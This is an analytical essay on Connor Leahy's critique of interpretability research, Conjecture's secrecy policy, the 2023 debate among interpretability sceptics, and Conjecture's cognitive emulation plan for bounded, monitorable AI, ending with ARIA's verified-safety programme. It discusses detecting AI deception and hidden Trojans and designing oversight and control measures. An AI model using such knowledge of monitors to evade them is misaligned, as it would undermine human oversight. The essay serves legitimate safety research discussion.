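Anthropic may have reasonably judged that the behaviour was too mild or too rare to justify a delay, or perhaps no plausible finding would have stopped the release. One case can't settle which. Anthropic also ran the inspection, interpreted the result and made the decision itself. This falls short of submitting to control, which would require someone else to have the power to block the release.

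Google DeepMind's use of probes to detect misuse of Gemini is better evidence against Leahy, because the company is using interpretability in a live product. But those probes mostly restrict users, and a company has much stronger commercial reasons to stop customers from misusing its product than to limit the product itself because of a probe's results.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that companies should hurry to understand their models before the models become too powerful. He compares AI to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. Leahy could accept that as a description of how companies behave, but he and Amodei disagree about whether steering is enough.

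None of this proves safety-washing. Leahy's summary offers no evidence of how much interpretability improves Anthropic's reputation or whom it has misled. Publishing the Sonnet result also made a perfect score look worse, which is an odd way to make a model look safe. The charge was stronger in 2023, when interpretability had done so little to reduce existential risk that even a small benefit to a company's image would have outweighed it. The charge is weaker now, though a company can still gain a reputation for caution from inspections that never delay anything.

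### Keeping dangerous results secret

Conjecture had a policy for the publishing problem well before the talk. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. The company expected alignment research to produce some of this information by accident.

The policy sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only named people can know about a secret project, and only particular groups can know about a private one. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities is secret by default. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Even Conjecture's interest in a known technique for training networks faster counts as sensitive, because disclosing it could draw attention to the technique.

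The company justified these walls with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, so a secret that the whole company knows would probably get out.

The policy gives one person, the infohazard coordinator, access to everything. At Conjecture this was Leahy. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was a suspect himself. A deliberate leak meant dismissal. Conjecture argued that whoever runs the company needs an overview of all its work.

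*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* objects that this policy concentrates power in the chief executive even more than at a typical technology company. Employees who don't know what their colleagues are working on cannot judge the company's strategy, and may not know whether they are adding to the risk. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice. It is still a real weakness, because if institutions can't resist using capability gains, as Leahy argues, then a policy that hides them from everyone except the head of the institution depends heavily on that person's restraint.

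The policy also had little effect on other companies. Conjecture reported that many were supportive in conversation, but none had publicly committed to anything similar. This fits Leahy's point about poor coordination. A commenter under Leahy's summary suggested a vetted network for sharing results, but noted that members might later take jobs at companies focused on capabilities.

Nor did the policy treat all interpretability as dangerous. Conjecture published its sparse autoencoder report less than five months later.

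### The other sceptics of 2023

Leahy wrote that several people seemed to be reaching similar conclusions and linked to a recent post, apparently Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), published twelve days earlier. Their views were not fully independent, since Segerie credits Leahy with the example of an AI that follows a recipe book, used to show that a network's internals can't explain everything it does.

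Segerie's case is broader than Leahy's. He argues that for almost any safety goal, some other method would probably work better, and that interpretability attracts too many junior researchers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. He says the research could also do harm, because developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety, which makes findings easier to use for capabilities. He also warns that researchers easily mistake a partial explanation for a guarantee, and he shares Leahy's concern about safety-washing. He would put more effort into governance and coordination.

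Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, commented under Leahy's summary that he had reached similar conclusions and had written a series of posts about them. He mainly complained that engineers didn't use interpretability tools. According to Segerie's summary of the series, nobody had publicly reported using one in a leading model such as ChatGPT, and researchers relied on toy problems and hand-picked examples. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion simply checked how similar each picture was to a list of forbidden concepts. Casper wanted harder tests, and he discussed a benchmark with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023) that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojan horses hidden in neural networks.

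Casper's criticism is hard to reconcile with Leahy's. If the tools are too weak for engineers to use, they should also be too weak to speed up AI. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* likewise argued that pessimism about interpretability should extend to its effect on capabilities.

Leahy's best answer would be that capabilities research requires much less understanding. H3's designers needed only a hint about induction heads, not a complete or even correct account of them, and they could use perplexity to check whether it had worked. Someone trying to rule out deception needs a correct account and has no such score to check it against. Interpretability could therefore be useless for safety and still slightly useful for capabilities. This doesn't show that the benefit to capabilities is large, and in 2023 there was little sign that it was.

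Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie, arguing that nobody can foresee what a scientific breakthrough will make possible. Galileo, for example, could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, and that one still has to weigh the good against the bad. Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, replied that the alternatives were even harder. A later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, argues that anyone making such a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability fails in the vast majority of plausible futures. Leahy has less to prove because his claim is about what happens by default.

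In a later review of his own post, Segerie said he was still glad he had written it but that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Given their poor results in the 2025 tests, his original doubts have held up better than his reason for softening them.

The most useful exchange was a September 2023 discussion between Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*. Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability research was very bad. But he thought proper reverse engineering was feasible, because a network that works well on new data must have learned something simpler than its billions of weights suggest. Success would mean people could write a decent language model by hand, without training one.

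Segerie objected that such knowledge would be far more useful for capabilities than for safety, because engineers could use it to optimise each part of the program. Bushnaq largely conceded the danger. He said that quantum mechanics had led to both the laser and the atomic bomb, and he expected at least some of what researchers learn from interpretability to be usable for capabilities. He still thought the risk was worth taking, because he saw no way to align a system much smarter than people without a solid theory of how it works.

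Segerie and Bushnaq continued to disagree, mostly about the alternatives. Segerie thought developers could build systems from parts that people can monitor, while Bushnaq did not expect such shortcuts to work against a smarter AI. Secrecy made the disagreement harder to resolve. Bushnaq declined to explain how his reverse engineering might work, because the details could be dangerous, and Segerie found it hard to believe in good interpretability research that nobody had published.

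## Cognitive emulation, the programme that replaced interpretability

Segerie's alternative to reverse engineering, building AI from parts that people can monitor, was close to what Conjecture had been pursuing since February 2023 under the name cognitive emulation (CoEm). Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building bounded systems, whose capabilities developers can reliably limit in advance, rather than aligned AGIs, which people could leave to pursue humanity's interests unsupervised. Conjecture thought bounded systems would be far simpler to build and could then help with the harder problem of building aligned AGIs.

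Interpretability researchers try to understand a network that has already been trained. In cognitive emulation, developers would first choose a way of doing a task that a person could follow, then build a system that does it that way, so they would understand the system because they had designed it.

### The five parts of the proposal

Conjecture wanted to build AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess" by copying the logic of human thought rather than the brain's neurons. A step in the reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gave the result a person's reasoning would give and had no hidden side effects. An older proposal was to scan a particular person's brain and run the copy on a computer. People who consider that safe trust the copying process, but the copy would still be a black box, and Conjecture wanted a system that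 people could understand.

Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. Most modern machine learning and much of human intuition are Magic by this definition. The company accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to record where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors unless the programmer marks a block of code as "unsafe", so anyone looking for such an error knows where to start.

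With less Magic, developers should be able to predict and limit what a system can do. They could not do this for GPT-3, and people discovered many of its abilities only long after its release. Conjecture wanted to keep systems within the human range because laws and institutions are already designed around human abilities. Its test was that replacing the people in any scheme with CoEms should not drastically change how the scheme works. Conjecture argued that society has long experience of how people fail, but did not claim that people are inherently safe.

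The last part of the proposal concerns correction. Conjecture calls people "corrigible-ish" because an employer can pay them to do many different jobs, and they can concentrate on goals as arbitrary as finishing a video game in record time. Conjecture expected cognitive emulations to have this flexibility without human emotions or desires. A careful user could then use them to speed up alignment research enormously, ideally before anyone deployed an AGI. The proposal offers no protection against a malicious or negligent user.

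### A refund decided in two ways

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the engineering more clearly. Developers would train models for specific, predictable tasks, use large language models sparingly, collect working procedures in a library and keep a person involved.

Suppose a shop refunds items returned within 30 days but deducts 15% if the customer opened the box. A customer writes: "I bought this kettle on 3 March for £40. The box was already open when it came, and I posted it back on 28 March." The right refund is £40, because somebody else opened the box.

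The shop could give the email and the policy to one large model. If the model offers £34, it may have misunderstood who opened the box, misread the policy or made some stranger mistake. The shop can ask for an explanation, but the model's written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

The shop could also divide the work into steps:

| Step | Who or what does it | Check | Magic that remains |
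|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dates and price | Small language model | A program compares them with the shop's records | How the model reads the email, though most errors get caught |
| Decide whether the customer opened the box | Small language model | The model must quote the sentence it relied on | The whole judgement |
| Count the days and calculate the refund | Ordinary program | Tests with known answers | None |
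| Write the reply | Small language model | A program checks the amount | The choice of words |
| Approve the payment | Employee | Later audit | The employee's intuition |

If the second step goes wrong, this system also offers £34. But the employee can see the mistake at once, because the record has the answer "customer opened it" next to the sentence "The box was already open when it came". The system still contains Magic, but the shop knows where it is and what it can cost. An error in that step changes this refund by £6, and the program can refuse to pay more than the recorded price of £40.

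The shop could put the same £40 limit on the large model's payments, so it could limit the damage without understanding the model. The advantage of the steps is that the shop can find and fix a mistake.

Alignment research would be much harder to divide up. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a promising research idea the way a shop can write down its refund policy, so most of the work would fall into steps like the second one. A chess player commenting on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* made a similar point about Conjecture's own example. The player said that most of their good moves came from intuition they could not explain, and thought AlphaZero worked in much the same way, since it combines a neural network's sense of good moves with a search through possible continuations. If people are good at chess largely because of Magic, a system that is good at chess for the same reasons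 will also contain a lot of it.

### How much interpretability the plan would need

Another commenter guessed that the plan meant "lots of mechanistic interpretability research", in which researchers would identify subsystems inside language models and explain them one by one until little Magic remained. The commenter liked the idea but doubted how far it could go. They had closely studied only one result in this area, on how transformers learn from their prompts, and it gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models.

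If the guess was right, Conjecture had replaced interpretability with a programme that depended on it. The July introduction suggests an easier route: dividing up the task and leaving each small model unexplained. The refund system works this way, and nobody has to look inside its language models. But the quotation check catches a bad judgement only if somebody reads the quotation and disagrees. Where people cannot easily tell good judgements from bad ones, developers would again want to know what was happening inside the network.

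A third commenter objected that an AI made of several components is not automatically easier to understand or correct, and that developers would have to show that it is for each design. That is right, and it also applies to Conjecture's claim about bounds, since many simple parts can interact in ways nobody planned.

### The environment and the number of copies

Leahy expected an AGI to do much of its thinking outside its network, where a model of the network would miss it. Cognitive emulation deliberately puts that thinking outside the network and keeps it readable. This is better than asking a large model to write down its reasoning. In the refund system, the program that calculates the payment receives only the recorded answer about the box, so no unrecorded reason can affect the calculation. How the small model reached that answer is still unknown.

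The environment remains a problem. Suppose customers discover that the phrase "already open when it came" always gets them a full refund. In a shop with twenty clerks, somebody might become suspicious, but ten thousand copies of the refund system would keep paying. Each refund would stay within the £40 limit, but the total loss would be unlimited unless somebody had capped that too. To predict this, the shop needs to know about its customers as well as its software.

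Speed and copying also raise doubts about what "human-level" means. A commenter on *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, which three readers posted in March 2023, asked whether an AI that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within the human range. A commenter on the original proposal reported that someone from Conjecture had described a human-level system that would be safe to run at human speed. The commenter replied that one such system would be about as useful as hiring someone, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different AI.

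This is a serious problem for the proposal. It matters little for refunds, because a thousand copies of the refund system still can't do anything except refunds. But Conjecture wanted CoEms to speed up alignment research enormously, and human-level researchers can do that only if they are very fast or very numerous. Experience with people would then no longer be a good guide. The proposal set no limit on the speed or number of CoEms.

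The three readers also asked how anyone would forecast what an understandable system might become. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same person will be able to do at thirty. Leahy made nearly the same point about AGI in his talk that month, arguing that a model of a system also has to cover how it learns. Conjecture could avoid the problem by freezing each component after training, but the system would then be less able to learn from its work.

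### Missing details and doubtful competitiveness

Most of the early criticism was about how little Conjecture had revealed. Garrett Baker asked for one concrete line of research the company was pursuing, because he expected alignment problems to show up only in concrete plans. Other readers called the proposal a wish, or a list of desirable properties with no method for achieving them. Conjecture had already said it would share few technical details, since most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One commenter could not see why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI secret. But a method for building human-level AI out of understandable parts would also be a way to build more capable AI, so the secrecy was at least consistent with Leahy's views about publishing.

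It also left outsiders with little to assess. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* describes the project as "incredibly ambitious" and suggests that Conjecture show the details to a small group of trusted researchers. Conjecture objected that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. They replied, fairly, that there was too little public information to engage with.

Conjecture replied to the three readers, calling their questions great and promising a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether the answers were still coming, and the discussion contains no reply.

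Wei Dai questioned the claim that people know how to build safe and beneficial systems out of human-level parts. Companies consist of people, yet AI companies were in a race that Conjecture itself considered dangerous. Another commenter pointed to food and medicine, which are much safer than in Victorian times. This example only weakly supports Conjecture's claim, because those improvements took generations and many people died in the meantime.

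Another doubt was whether cognitive emulation could compete. Conjecture admitted that it was a slower path to AGI. As a comparison, it noted that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue required a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some ways the simpler system. One commenter thought the plan resembled the kind of AI that people had tried to build, without success, before deep learning.

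Another commenter had once considered a similar project but now expected AGI in under five years. This commenter roughly guessed that the work would take Conjecture 10 to 15 years with perhaps a few million dollars, and that finishing in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars or more. However, the commenter had in mind something closer to a model of the brain than Conjecture did, which would be harder to build. Another reader was glad that somebody was trying a very different approach, since nobody knew how to solve alignment. This uncertainty is a good reason for a small company to try the approach, but it doesn't make others likely to follow.

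*A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* warns that the mere existence of a successful CoEm design could lead other developers to reproduce its abilities without its safety properties.

### A plan that depends on a ban

Conjecture did not expect a technical programme alone to solve these problems. In their June 2023 reply to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the company's leaders wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. They also argued that the leading labs were building it because they wanted to, not because investors and markets were forcing them.

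Cognitive emulation makes much more sense if governments also ban large opaque systems above some level of capability. Companies will not use most safety methods unless they are cheap and fit onto the models they already make. Under a ban, a slow and expensive alternative would not have to beat the prohibited systems, only be useful enough for people to accept the prohibition. A commenter under the original proposal thought the human limit could even become a simple law forbidding an AI to do anything that you couldn't pay an employee to do.

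But this means that cognitive emulation requires more political restraint than interpretability does. A company can add a probe to a model it already planned to sell, but it would have to give up that model to adopt cognitive emulation. Leahy's claim that institutions are not set up to turn down capability gains therefore counts against his own programme at least as much as against interpretability.

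Leahy could reply that a ban would change what institutions are willing to do. But it would also make interpretability safer, because developers could not legally use its findings to build superintelligence. A fair comparison assumes the same political conditions for both programmes. Without a ban, interpretability may help capabilities, and cognitive emulation will probably lose to faster methods. A ban would remove most of the political argument against interpretability.

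### From safety proposal to cognitive software

Conjecture increasingly presented cognitive emulation as a way to build dependable software. In the July 2023 introduction, it had already promised to automate business workflows in language users could read and edit. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Leahy and his Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour described the goal as running "cognitive programs", the kind of instructions a manager could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern.

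Leahy and Alfour compared AI development with a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database. Its code had become so tangled that after changing a single line, programmers had to run millions of tests, which took days. They argued that AI developers are worse off, because Oracle could test each part separately. When developers adjust a neural network to do better on one evaluation, it may do worse on another, and they cannot predict which.

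In ordinary engineering, a lack of understanding eventually stops progress because the product breaks. AI developers, however, can make a system more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Cognitive emulation would restore the usual limit by letting developers build only what they understood, which would make development safer but also slower.

Leahy and Alfour also argued that simple systems make it easier to hold people responsible. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line, its author and the managers who approved it. When a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. This is a more practical answer to Leahy's worry about institutions than anything in the 2023 proposal, because regulators and courts could act on readable records,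 though somebody would still have to require companies to keep them.

The roadmap exaggerates when it says that people "can't look inside of or understand" a neural network. By December 2024, researchers had found features inside language models and adjusted those features to change the models' behaviour. Their understanding was partial, but so is anyone's understanding of the Magic in a cognitive program.

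Conjecture's undated homepage, *Redefining AI Safety*, describes the product as a way to turn experts' workflows into reusable AI pipelines. This is a sensible use of the method, and much closer to the refund example than to research on controlling superintelligence. Neither of the 2023 documents reports an experiment testing whether a cognitive emulation system stayed within its predicted limits, which is the evidence the safety case most needs.

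The speed of AI progress has since caused trouble for a better-funded attempt to build AI with verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA, a British government research funder, had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop machine learning for such systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA did not intend to imitate human reasoning, but like Conjecture it wanted safety to be part of the design.

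ARIA cancelled that part of the programme in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities, so a specialised team seemed much less valuable. The commenters who had doubted that Conjecture had enough time were worried about the same thing.

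ARIA now funds tools for checking what general AI systems produce. An AI writes a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets a specification, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. The current edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test this on real software and hardware. However large or opaque the AI is, the guarantee depends only on the checker and the specification. This follows Conjecture's idea of knowing exactly where the Magic is, but without keeping it small. It works only where people can state precisely what they want, as they can for a firewall but not yet for an aligned AGI.
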